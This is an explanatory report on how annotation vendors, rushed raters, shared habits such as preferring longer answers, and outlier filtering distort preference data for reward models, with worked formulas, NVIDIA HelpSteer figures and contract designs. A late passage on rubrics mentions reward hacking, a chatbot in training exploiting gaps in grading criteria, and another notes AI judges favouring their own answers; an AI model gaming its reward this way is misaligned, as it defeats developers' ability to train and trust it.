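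When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The training still helped somewhat at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. It made little difference whether the errors fell on all comparisons equally or mostly on close ones.

If every minority choice counts as noise, careful raters who split 80–20 produce 20% noise. With η at 0.7, noise rises to 29%, still in the range where losses are moderate. With η at 0.3, it would be 41%. These results suggest that a developer can tolerate raters who guess on three items in ten, but not seven in ten. The exact thresholds may not hold for larger models or other training methods. The experiment also did not include errors that consistently favoured some feature of the answers, such as length.

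### When careless raters share a habit

Now suppose that careless raters pick the longer answer instead of flipping a coin. In one comparison the shorter answer is better, and 60% of careful raters prefer it. With η at 0.7, the share of records in its favor is

$$\eta p = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

so the reward model learns that the longer answer is better. The order reverses whenever $p$ is below $1/(2\eta)$. With η at 0.7, that covers every comparison in which fewer than 71% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer. With η at 0.9, it still covers those below 56%. When the longer answer is the better one, the same habit raises a 60% preference to 72%. The reward model therefore treats length as a merit in itself, and a chatbot trained towards its scores will write longer answers.

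Asking more people doesn't help. The table shows how often a majority of raters picks the shorter, better answer in this example.

| Raters per comparison | Careless raters flip a coin | Careless raters pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 42% |
| 5 | 63% | 35% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |

Adding raters brings the recorded share closer to its average. That average favors the better answer if careless raters guess, but the worse one if they share a habit. In the second case, a larger sample only makes the developer more confident of the wrong result.

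Raters can pick up the same habit from a reviewer who rewards detail, a guide that several hundred of them follow, or a chatbot they all consult. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three freely available language models judge pairs of answers, and the models reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Raters who copied such a model would all tend to prefer the answer in whichever position it favors.

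Published data allow a rough test of whether raters prefer longer answers. NVIDIA has released several datasets of human judgments that it bought from vendors. In the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness score was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the second, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), it was 0.08. Always preferring the longer answer can't have been very common among the second group of raters. But a low correlation doesn't entirely rule out this shortcut, because careful raters who slightly prefer short answers can offset careless ones who always prefer long ones.

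A developer can also impose a shared rule on purpose. In its guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA told raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they considered tied. This also biases the data in a consistent direction, but NVIDIA chose that direction and can account for it.

### When disagreement disappears

In the earlier example of two correct answers, 70% of careful readers prefer the friendly one and 30% prefer the brisk one. If the vendor gives the comparison to three raters and delivers only the majority's choice, the friendly answer wins in 78% of such records. With five raters it wins in 84%, and it wins in every record if a rule says that friendliness always wins. The true score gap is 0.85, but the reward model learns a gap of 1.29 with three raters and 1.64 with five. Under the rule, it learns as large a gap as its training allows. The developer will read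 the inflated gap as near certainty, and its chatbot may end up friendly towards everyone, including the 30% of readers who prefer a brisk answer.

Majority votes exaggerate preferences and coin flips weaken them, so a vendor that does both can deliver data that look right. If η is 0.7, meaning raters guess on three items in ten, coin flips reduce a 70% preference to 64%, and a majority vote of three raises it back to 70%. The two effects also nearly cancel for preferences of 60% and 90%, so a developer could find that its reward model's probabilities match the public's actual preferences and not notice that raters had been guessing.

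The most extensive critique of forced agreement is *The Consensus Trap*, a literature review by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026). They started with almost 31,000 papers from seven conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and analyzed the 346 in which data labeling was a substantial part of the work. They argue that the field treats annotators as "noisy sensors" of a single truth and so mistakes differences of opinion for errors. In their view, the usual measures of agreement make this worse because removing divergent annotators or labels raises the score. They also report that annotators who fear losing their pay suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants, which produces agreement even before any annotators or labels are removed.

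One study in the review let users choose which groups' opinions a toxic-comment classifier should reflect, and their choices changed 14% of its classifications. At that rate, when a company trains a chatbot on one group's majority opinion, another group would have judged a considerable share of the answers differently.

The review is less convincing where it suggests that high agreement always comes at the expense of dissent. Raters also agree when a question is easy or when someone has explained an unclear rule. Much of the reviewed work concerns hate speech, safety and other topics on which people's backgrounds strongly affect their judgments. Fewer people will sincerely disagree about whether a power bank may go in an aircraft hold. Keeping all disagreement also makes it hard to tell random guesses from real differences of opinion. A 70–30 split can mean that 30% of careful readers prefer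 the brisk answer, or that 21% do and the raters guessed on three items in ten.

The review also cites a case where discussion among raters was necessary. In a study of hate speech in conflict zones, annotators disagreed on up to 71% of items, and local experts could resolve the differences only by talking. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings might also work if the raters recorded their reasons and the vendor kept their first answers.

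### Agreement before and after filtering

NVIDIA's datasets show how much discarding data can raise agreement figures. Unlike most developers, NVIDIA names its vendors and describes its checks in its papers. The papers measure agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. For the second paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters choose between two answers and say how much better one was, from "slightly better" to "much better".

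| Dataset | Vendor | Raters per item | Agreement | What was discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness scores) | Scale AI | 3 to 5, average 3.41 | 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end | about half of all ratings |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | 3 to 5 | 0.489 raw, 0.878 at the end | 10% of comparisons for disagreement, then 22% as near-ties |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Scale AI and Translated | 3 to 5 | 0.890 after filtering | outlying ratings and comparisons with wide disagreement |

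HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three judgments closest to one another for each comparison, and dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. These steps alone raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but this method is almost guaranteed to improve it. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will match, so keeping the closest three would show perfect agreement even if nobody had read the answers. The effect is weaker in NVIDIA's data because the scale has six steps and many comparisons had only three raters, but the final kappa of 0.878 is still a poor measure of how carefully the raters read.

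Dropping the near-ties raised the figure further, to 0.878. In these comparisons the raters leaned slightly in different directions, so many were probably matters of taste. A reward model trained on the remaining 7,118 pairs learns from few comparisons that divide people.

The rise in HelpSteer2 is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, which should produce real agreement. They also kept only the three closest ratings. Scale AI had people review every rating at least twice, and removed the work of raters who it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. A rater with unusual but sincere taste would look much like one who guesses. Jha notes that the published dataset doesn't identify the raters, so outsiders can't check which kind Scale AI removed.

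The filtering seems to have produced more useful data. NVIDIA had also used Scale AI for the original HelpSteer, but with one rater per answer and about 200 raters in all, compared with about 1,000 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3 70B, on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. It scored 66.1% with HelpSteer, 88.8% with HelpSteer2, and 73.9% with an Anthropic dataset about ten times as large as HelpSteer2.

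The better checks don't explain all of the improvement. HelpSteer2 also had different questions, and its answers came from stronger models and were three times as long on average. And because every pair in RewardBench has one correct choice, the test can't measure what a reward model loses when its training data contains no disagreement. Removing minority tastes from the data raises the score just as removing errors does.

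### Whether the vendor is the cause

All of these faults would also occur if developers hired raters themselves. An employee with an hourly target can guess as easily as a contractor, and people who have never worked for a vendor may still assume that a longer answer is more thorough. NVIDIA removed most of the disagreement from HelpSteer2-Preference on its own initiative. Measuring a vendor's effect would require comparing the data it delivers with what the same people would have produced on the same items without it, or for another vendor.

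No public study appears to have varied the vendor while holding both the task and the raters fixed. A researcher could randomly assign the same people to two vendors' pay terms, briefings and reviewers, but vendors have little reason to cooperate.

Among preference datasets, *HelpSteer3-Preference* comes closest to showing how vendors affect ratings, because it reports which vendor supplied which part. Scale AI recruited the raters for general questions, science and programming, and Translated recruited those for questions in languages other than English. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often said "slightly better". The researchers suspected that Scale AI might train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also thought the multilingual questions might have been easier, so that the models' answers differed less.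 Those questions came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations with ChatGPT, while the general and science questions came from a newer one called WildChat.

| Data | Vendor | Source of questions | Spread of judgments | Most common judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | 2.04 | clearly better |
| Science | Scale AI | WildChat | 2.06 | clearly better |
| Programming | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 1.92 | clearly better |
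| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 1.70 | close to a tie |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | mostly ShareGPT | 1.72 | close to a tie |

Neither the vendor nor the source of the questions explains every row by itself. Scale AI's raters gave hedged judgments in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the programming questions drew strong judgments even though they came from ShareGPT. Where the raters lived may also matter, since people in different countries may use the same scale differently. About 57% of those who judged general questions lived in the United States, compared with under 6% of those who judged multilingual ones.

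If vendors do train raters to be more or less emphatic, this could affect a reward model considerably. The most successful pairwise training method that Wang and colleagues tried multiplies each record's weight by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". A developer that combined data from an emphatic vendor and a cautious one would unintentionally give the emphatic vendor more influence.

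The evidence on images is better. For *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had four annotation companies and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk outline surgical instruments in the same video frames, following the same instructions. About 20% of the Mechanical Turk work was spam, even though the researchers admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 5,000 completed tasks. The companies delivered no spam, made serious errors far less often, and charged a median of 61% less.

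On Mechanical Turk, requesters deal with raters more or less directly, with no vendor to train or supervise them. On this evidence, removing the vendor would make the data worse. But a developer that hired its own staff would presumably train them too, so the experiment shows the value of supervision more than that of an outside firm. The companies' annotators also typically worked in shared offices, unlike the remote contractors who sent spam to Scale AI's Bulba project.

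The same experiment casts doubt on vendors' internal checks. The researchers obtained the outlines from before and after each company's reviewers corrected them. With detailed instructions, the reviewers made no difference to median quality at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions helped much more. However, the researchers didn't answer the companies' questions about the instructions, so the reviewers couldn't get them clarified, as a good vendor would for its clients. The result also doesn't carry over directly to preference data, where a reviewer has no visible outline to correct.

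*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) used a design that would suit preference data. Two vendors and the researchers labeled the same product reviews, and the researchers then trained identical models on each set of labels. This shows how differences between suppliers affect the finished model. But each vendor used its own raters, so the design can't separate the effect of a vendor's management from that of its choice of raters.

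The vendor's own effect is therefore unproven, but some possible effects are more plausible than others. A vendor probably doesn't make individuals much more likely to guess than an employer with the same deadlines would. It can give thousands of people the same briefing, which spreads a mistaken habit further than separate employers would. It can also settle disagreements before the developer sees them. When NVIDIA discarded outlying judgments, it still had the raw ones and could publish both agreement figures. A developer whose vendor discards outliers may not know there were any.

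### How much of the harm developers can undo

Developers can filter out doubtful records, use training methods that allow for noise, and combine data from several sources. Together these measures probably prevent much of the harm from guessing.

A developer that knows η can even reverse the effect of coin flips. Rearranging the formula for random carelessness gives

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{observed share} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta}$$

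which turns the observed 0.71 back into 0.8 when η is 0.7. Training methods that allow for noise rely on similar reasoning. Label smoothing, for example, trains the reward model as though each recorded choice had some chance of being wrong.

If the careless raters share a habit, the same correction makes the estimate worse. In the example with the longer answer, the observed share is 0.42 and the true share is 0.6, but the formula returns 0.39. The developer would have to know the habit to correct for it. If it knew that the careless raters always picked the longer answer, it could divide 0.42 by 0.7 and recover 0.6.

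Filtering has the same weakness. Gao and colleagues kept only the preferences in which they had at least 80% confidence. This discarded more than half the data but still improved the trained model when the errors were concentrated on close comparisons. It did not help with completely random errors, which were as common among the confident preferences as among the rest. But the researchers calculated their confidence from the answer key, which a developer doesn't have. If the developer instead uses a reward model trained on data that favors longer answers, the model will assign the lowest confidence to records in which someone chose the shorter answer, and the filter would remove the careful raters' work first.

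HelpSteer2 reduced this danger by asking raters to score length separately from helpfulness. Wang and colleagues think this helps a reward model avoid confusing the two. Separate scores would work less well if the raters themselves confused length with helpfulness.

Combining sources of preference data helps if their errors differ. If one vendor's careless raters always choose the longer answer and another's always choose the shorter one, the better answer's observed shares in the example are 0.42 and 0.72. The average is 0.57, the same as if the careless raters had flipped coins, and the better answer is ahead again. Combining the vendors changes nothing if both have raters who prefer long answers. A developer can also bypass vendors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from the choices of ordinary chatbot users, with a quality check built into the collection. Users have no reviewer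 to please, but some will also pick the longer answer without reading it.

Jha's results at first seem to support the view that most differences between raters average out. The study used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

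Part of the 9.2% may be chance. If all four raters came from a single group in which 80% preferred A, two pairs that each agreed on a winner would still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. The ranking's stability was also partly luck. Only one of the five gaps between neighboring models was large, and the closest pair, 0.8 percentage points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places in 28% of cases. Jha estimates that this would rise to 86% with ten models. Jha suspects that reward models are more vulnerable than rankings because they train on individual choices, but tested only language models that act as judges. All three judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, two by a significant 5 to 7 percentage points and the third by about 4.

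No training method can restore disagreement that a vendor has deleted. For that, the developer needs the raters' original answers.

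## Contracts and checks that reduce the distortion

A developer can use the main contract to secure the raters' original answers and to make careless work less profitable for the vendor and harder to hide.

### Test items that only the developer can recognize

Gold items usually test raters, but a developer can also use them to test a vendor. The developer writes the items itself, mixes them into the batch, keeps the answers private, and pays the vendor according to how many the vendor's raters get right.

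Suppose 100 of the 1,000 comparisons in a $6,000 batch are gold items, and careful raters get 95 of them right. If the vendor lets its raters spend six minutes instead of twelve on one comparison in five, it saves 20 hours of wages, or $400. If the hurried raters are only guessing on those comparisons, they will get about 86 gold items right instead of 95. Haste stops paying once each correct answer is worth more than

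$$\frac{400}{95-86} \approx 44$$

dollars to the vendor. The developer could pay $45 for each one plus a fixed $1,725, and a careful vendor would still receive $6,000 on average.

The scheme fails if the gold items are easy, because few vendors would sign the contract it would then require. If raters who skim get 85% of the gold items right, the hurried batch scores 93 instead of 95, and the developer has to pay more than $200 for each correct answer. To keep the average payment at $6,000, the developer would then have to charge the vendor a fixed $13,000. Luck alone would typically move the vendor's pay by more than $400 per batch.

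A vendor can also learn to spot gold items, and more easily than a rater can, because it sees every rater's items. If the developer reuses a gold item, the vendor can find it by searching for text that appears in two batches, then give it to its best raters. Writing new gold items for each batch would defeat this search, but it is expensive. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to write and check each item, a batch with 100 gold items would cost $5,000.

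Researchers who recruit raters themselves often use cheap test items. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of how well AI models judge answers about long videos, paid people an average of $8.23 an hour to choose between pairs of answers. One item in ten was a trivial attention check, and the researchers discarded all ratings from anyone who failed. The whole project took 87 hours and cost about $716 in wages, so the checks probably cost less than $72. But checks this easy fail to catch most skimming.

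Many projects publish nothing about such tests. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 69 of them, about half, did not clearly report any quality checks, and that only 12 tested their annotators. Little public evidence shows whether the large chatbot developers hide test items from their vendors.

### Spot checks with penalties

A developer doesn't need to write test items if it chooses what to check after delivery, when the vendor can no longer treat those comparisons differently. In the earlier example, a vendor that hid 20 bad comparisons gained $400 to share with its raters. Suppose the developer's experts judge some of the same comparisons again and expose a false report one time in four. If $F$ is the total amount the vendor loses when this happens, hiding the faults doesn't pay as long as

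$$\tfrac{1}{4}F \ge 400, \quad \text{that is,} \quad F \ge 1600$$

The $1,600 includes any refund, so if the developer takes back the $400, the fine can be $1,200. Honest reports also restore the financial reason to read carefully.

| Chance of exposing a false report | Smallest penalty that works | Share of the $5,000 batch price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $800 | 16% |
| 1 in 4 | $1,600 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | $4,000 | 80% |
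| 1 in 20 | $8,000 | 160% |

The developer would spend the least by checking very rarely and setting an enormous penalty. But a vendor may refuse to risk more than the price of the batch, and a small vendor may be unable to pay the penalty. A large customer can replace part of the penalty with the threat of ordering less next time.

Experts disagree with careful raters too, so some checks will wrongly flag an honest vendor. If this happens 5% of the time, dishonesty raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be at least $2,000. An honest vendor then expects to lose $100 per batch and will add that to its price. The developer can reduce false accusations by letting the vendor appeal, but a vendor that contests every finding may take up more of the experts' time than the checks did.

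Spot checks also fail if the developer stops making them. If the penalty works, the checks will find almost nothing, and the developer's staff will be tempted to stop. The vendor may then notice that nobody has asked about a batch for months. A contract that fixes the share of work to be checked makes such a lapse less likely. The Gujarat experiment used a similar rule, with engineers repeating 20% of the auditors' readings.

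*AIMS.au* (2025) describes a milder arrangement, in which an annotation company labeled corporate statements about modern slavery and the project combined the company's own checks with feedback on weekly samples. Feedback helps a vendor that has misunderstood the instructions, but it won't stop a vendor from rushing if it profits from doing so, unless a bad sample affects its pay or its next order.

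### Pay tied to a trained model

The developer can also pay the vendor according to how well a reward model trained on the vendor's batch predicts the choices of the developer's own staff. Tirole thought this kind of outcome could make a supervisor strict. The vendor must never see the comparisons used for the test. Unlike a test of individual raters, this payment scheme also rewards the vendor for recruiting better people and explaining the guidelines more clearly.

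*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* considers it infeasible to judge annotation for language models by the accuracy of the model trained on it, as some earlier models of data collection do, because developers mix data from many sources before training. This is a good objection to paying a vendor based on the quality of the finished chatbot, but it applies less to training a separate reward model on each batch. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* had only 7,118 pairs left for training, so a batch of several thousand comparisons may be enough to train a reward model.

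The result would still depend partly on luck. If a reward model predicts 70% of the staff's choices on a test of 500 comparisons, chance typically moves its score by about two percentage points. At $1,000 per point, that changes the vendor's pay by about $2,000. The developer can remove some of this luck by comparing reward models trained on two vendors' data on the same test, since an unusually hard set of questions would lower both scores. It would then send more of the next order to the vendor with the better score.

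A vendor can exploit the scheme without seeing the test. If the developer's staff tend to prefer long answers, the vendor can raise its pay by telling raters to prefer them too. It can also let a chatbot make all the choices, if a reward model trained on those choices scores well enough. The staff give only one preferred answer per comparison, so the vendor earns nothing for recording that 30% of raters preferred the other. Pay tied to a reward model's score therefore suits factual questions better than matters of taste. There seems to be no public example of a developer paying a vendor this way.

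### The same items at two vendors

If a developer sends 200 of every 1,000 comparisons to a second vendor as well, it pays about 20% more and can compare the answers without hiring an expert. Neither vendor should know which comparisons the other has. As long as careless raters choose at random, the two vendors agree on a share

$$A_{12} = \frac{1 + c\,\eta_1\eta_2}{2}$$

of the comparisons, where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are their raters' average annotation quality and $c$ depends on how closely careful raters agree. With $c$ at 0.43, two careful vendors agree on about 71.5% of comparisons. If one vendor's η falls to 0.7, they agree on about 65%, but the developer can't tell which vendor is at fault.

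A third vendor solves this problem. Suppose vendors 1 and 2 agree with each other on 71.5% of comparisons, and each agrees with vendor 3 on 65%. Then

$$\frac{\eta_3}{\eta_1} = \frac{2A_{23} - 1}{2A_{12} - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.43} \approx 0.7$$

so vendor 3's raters judge about 70% as many items carefully as vendor 1's. The developer doesn't need to know $c$ to work this out, which is a real advantage over an expert audit. It does need plenty of shared comparisons, because with only 200 of them, chance moves each agreement rate by about three percentage points.

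Comparing two vendors' labels is misleading if both vendors' raters take the same shortcut. Suppose 60% of careful raters pick the better answer, and the better answer is the longer one half the time. Two careful vendors then agree on 52% of comparisons. If raters at both vendors guess on 30% of items, agreement falls to 51%. If they pick the longer answer on those items instead, agreement rises to about 55%, and the developer would mistake the worst data for the work of the most careful raters.

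Two vendors may send the same comparison to the same person, because independent contractors can sign up with several platforms and some vendors pass work on to other firms when they are short of staff. There is no public data on how often people work for competing vendors. A developer can ask each vendor to name its subcontractors, but it can't easily check the list.

Miceli and colleagues found large companies comparing vendors with one another. Barber and Denain, who spoke or wrote to 18 people at AI developers and at firms that build training tasks for them, describe a related practice. A task that no model can solve may be impossible, so one founder's remedy was to have another annotator attempt it without help from the first annotator's solution. That settles the question for a spreadsheet exercise, but when the task is to choose between two poems, a second annotator only adds another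 preference.

### Limits on the subcontract

The developer can also restrict what the vendor may agree with its raters. Tirole cites a 1964 study of American weapons procurement that found contractors had "seldom been given a free hand in making subcontracting decisions". He also quotes a congressional report that describes the subcontracting rules as a balance between leaving the contractor responsible and ensuring the government got good value. Tirole wasn't certain that the rules existed to prevent collusion. They might simply have made contractors supervise their subcontractors more closely, which a developer would also welcome.

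A pay floor is the simplest such limit. Suppose the contract guarantees raters at least $20 for every hour they work, with no cap on the time per task. A rater who reads carefully no longer loses income, but the vendor must pay for the extra minutes, which gives it more reason to hurry its raters. The floor works better with a minimum time per task. If raters must spend at least ten minutes on each $6 comparison, the vendor pays at least $3.33 in wages for each one, instead of $2. Rushing then adds only $0.67 to the vendor's margin instead of $2, and the vendor gains nothing from it once the developer rejects one rushed comparison in nine, rather than one in three.

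When a contract sets a minimum time for each task, a rater can still read for six minutes and leave the page open for four. But the vendor gains nothing from the idle minutes, so it has less reason to ask for quick reading. It might instead try to save money on time that the contract doesn't cover, such as training or waiting for tasks. The minimum also makes the developer pay for minutes that an experienced rater doesn't need.

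Buyers can't enforce a pay floor unless they know what raters earn. In the modern slavery project, the researchers used the payment structure to estimate that the annotation company received at least $18 per hour of annotation. They also estimated that its annotators received a fair wage after the company's costs. This is more detail about pay than most published projects include, but payroll records would be better evidence than an estimate.

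*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that NVIDIA required its vendors' raters to give a reason of 10 to 50 words for each choice, and let them search the web but not use language models. A developer that sets such rules still has to trust the vendor if it leaves enforcement to them.

It would help developers to receive an anonymous code for each rater and the time spent on each item. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study in which people rated how attractive images were, started with 145 annotators and almost 100,000 ratings. The researchers excluded 16 annotators who contradicted their own earlier ratings or gave nearly everything the same score. They also removed 3,254 responses that were too quick.

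*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) used similar records to remove far more. Each annotator received 50 tasks, five of which had obvious answers. The researchers dropped people who failed these tests, gave the same response more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60% of tasks. This reduced 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412. All of these filters require rater codes. But the majority rule also removes people with unusual tastes, so a developer that wants to learn about taste should keep their answers and study them separately.

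A vendor can defeat checks on its raters by giving a flagged rater a new code or editing the recorded times. Both are harder if raters work in the developer's own software, as they do on the judging platform Microsoft has hosted for years. The developer then records the times and first answers itself.

Tirole also suggests limiting a supervisor to dividing a fixed reward among agents, with no power to change the total. A developer could set aside $500 per batch for bonuses that the vendor must pay out in full. The vendor then can't save money by calling good raters careless, and it has some reason to reward the best ones because it wants to keep them. It could still favor raters who work fast and never complain.

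Finally, the developer can hire the reviewers itself. Tirole cites a proposal for an independent board to evaluate American defense programs, because people deeply involved in a program tend to be biased about it. A reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays doesn't need to please the vendor. If each review takes six minutes and costs $2, checking one comparison in five adds $0.40, or about 7%, to the price of each comparison. Tirole warns that independent checkers are "not fool-proof" either, since someone has to check them. Defense contractors also gave jobs to officials they had dealt with, and a reviewer who hopes to work for the vendor may be as lenient as one it employs. The developer can reduce this risk by rotating reviewers between vendors.

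### Raters on the developer's own payroll

A developer that employs its own raters can see their original answers, set their pay and avoid paying the vendor's margin. It also doesn't have to show an outside firm what it is trying to teach its models. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, concern about revealing this led other AI companies to move work away from Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in Scale.

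xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the best-known example of a company with its own raters. Its annotation team had 1,500 members in September 2025, according to NDTV's *xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. On 12 September xAI dismissed at least 500 of its generalist "tutors". Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* adds that they lost access to its systems after the notice but would be paid until their contracts ended on 30 November. If so, xAI paid for about eleven weeks of work that it never received. A developer that buys by the batch can usually just stop ordering.

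xAI said it would immediately increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. By June 2026, however, it had stopped hiring them, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. Anonymous sources said this was at least partly because the overloaded personnel department often couldn't process new candidates, and that the pause was temporary. There had been more layoffs in March, and the leaders of two specialist teams had left. The same month, Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) reported that an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, would take over the tutors, who still numbered in the hundreds.

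xAI's experience suggests that a developer that hires its own raters can save the vendor's margin but then struggle with the recruiting that the margin paid for. It doesn't show whether xAI's tutors judge answers better than a vendor's raters would. xAI has also used vendors, as Scale AI's exposed project files showed.

In-house raters can skim too, and a manager supervises them instead of a vendor. If the company judges the manager by the number of finished comparisons, the manager has a reason to overlook careless work. The foremen in Crozier's studies sided with their workers even though they all worked for the same organization. But an in-house manager usually can't keep what the company saves on wages, so the manager is probably less tempted than a vendor.

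One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" as developers built their own data teams. The reasons they list are margins, secrecy and the developer's own expertise in fields such as AI research. Their interviews were about training tasks that software or another model grades, so they don't show whether developers are also bringing preference data in-house.

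### Recruiting raters directly

A developer can recruit raters through a platform such as Prolific and set their pay itself, without employing anyone. A bonus for careful work then goes directly to the rater, as in the bonus contracts researchers have studied. But the developer also has to explain the guidelines, answer questions, handle complaints and remove bad work.

Unusable annotations can cost more than the vendor's margin. If the virtual try-on researchers paid for every annotation they collected, they bought 2.4 for each one they kept after filtering annotators. In that case, a vendor that charged twice as much per annotation but delivered only usable work would have been cheaper. This ratio comes from annotators who judged images. A developer can also reduce the waste by choosing its platform carefully, since Xu and Malkin suspected far less chatbot use on Prolific than on Mechanical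 Turk.

Direct recruitment doesn't remove every intermediary, because the developer still relies on the platform to verify raters' identities and keep out banned raters. The developer may also find enough people to compare travel advice but not enough dermatologists.

### AI feedback and written criteria

A language model can judge the answers instead of a person. *HelpSteer3-Preference* names two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 judged the answers. A model doesn't get tired, and with no raters to pay, a vendor can't save money on their wages. A model can also compare far more answers than a team of people for the same money.

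But any bias in the model will affect all the records it judges. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. It also picked the right answer on only 86.0% of RewardBench, well behind the best reward models trained on human judgments. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger, and the paper describes RewardBench as out of date, partly because GPT-4 had determined some of the answers marked correct.

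Using several models as judges may not help much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that the answers they wrote all matched the same 41% of people's preferences. The study examined the models' writing, not their judgments, but if their judgments are as similar, a panel of different models would agree without reflecting what most people want.

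*HelpSteer3-Preference* also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest models. This suggests that human work is still useful, though not necessarily for comparing answers, because specialists also write questions, solutions and grading criteria.

With a rubric, a model checks each answer against criteria that a person has written, so nobody has to read thousands of answers in a hurry. The criteria have to be written carefully, because a chatbot in training will exploit any gap it finds. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this problem, known as reward hacking, as a top concern, and one founder said that checking for it took "many many iterations". Vendors often recruit the people who write the criteria, so the developer again has to find out how carefully they worked. One researcher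 asked how to make sure contractors were "not just using LLMs".

### When a vendor is worth keeping

One founder told Barber and Denain that the main value vendors add is that "they have the guys" to staff a project quickly. Another said that finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality was. Founders who sell this service have an interest in saying so, but a researcher at one of the newer AI developers agreed that it was difficult to find people who could oversee the work.

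More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and NVIDIA would have needed a very large recruiting operation to produce it alone. Two vendors managed the raters, and some projects required a relevant degree, work experience as a programmer or fluency in a particular language. NVIDIA credits strict recruitment, quality control and filtering for the high agreement among raters. But the vendors did the recruiting, so the claims about raters' qualifications probably rest largely on the vendors' own checks.

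A vendor can also spread its costs over several customers, while a developer that produces the same task in-house bears the full cost. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a training task costs four to five times as much if the buyer wants exclusive use of it. The vendor's advantage is smaller for preference data, because developers usually want people to compare answers from their own models.

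Expensive expert work may be the easiest kind to buy safely, because a thorough check is much easier to justify. If an expert on $100 an hour takes twelve minutes to check a $6 comparison, the check costs $20, more than three times the comparison's price. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. Two hours of the same expert's time would add only a fifth to the price of a $1,000 task. The developer also has more to lose from a bad task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A vendor that expects a thorough check also has more reason to pay its experts for careful work.

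A developer has the least reason to use a vendor when comparisons need no special knowledge and the developer expects steady work for several years. It can then train a few hundred raters of its own and keep them long enough to recover the cost.
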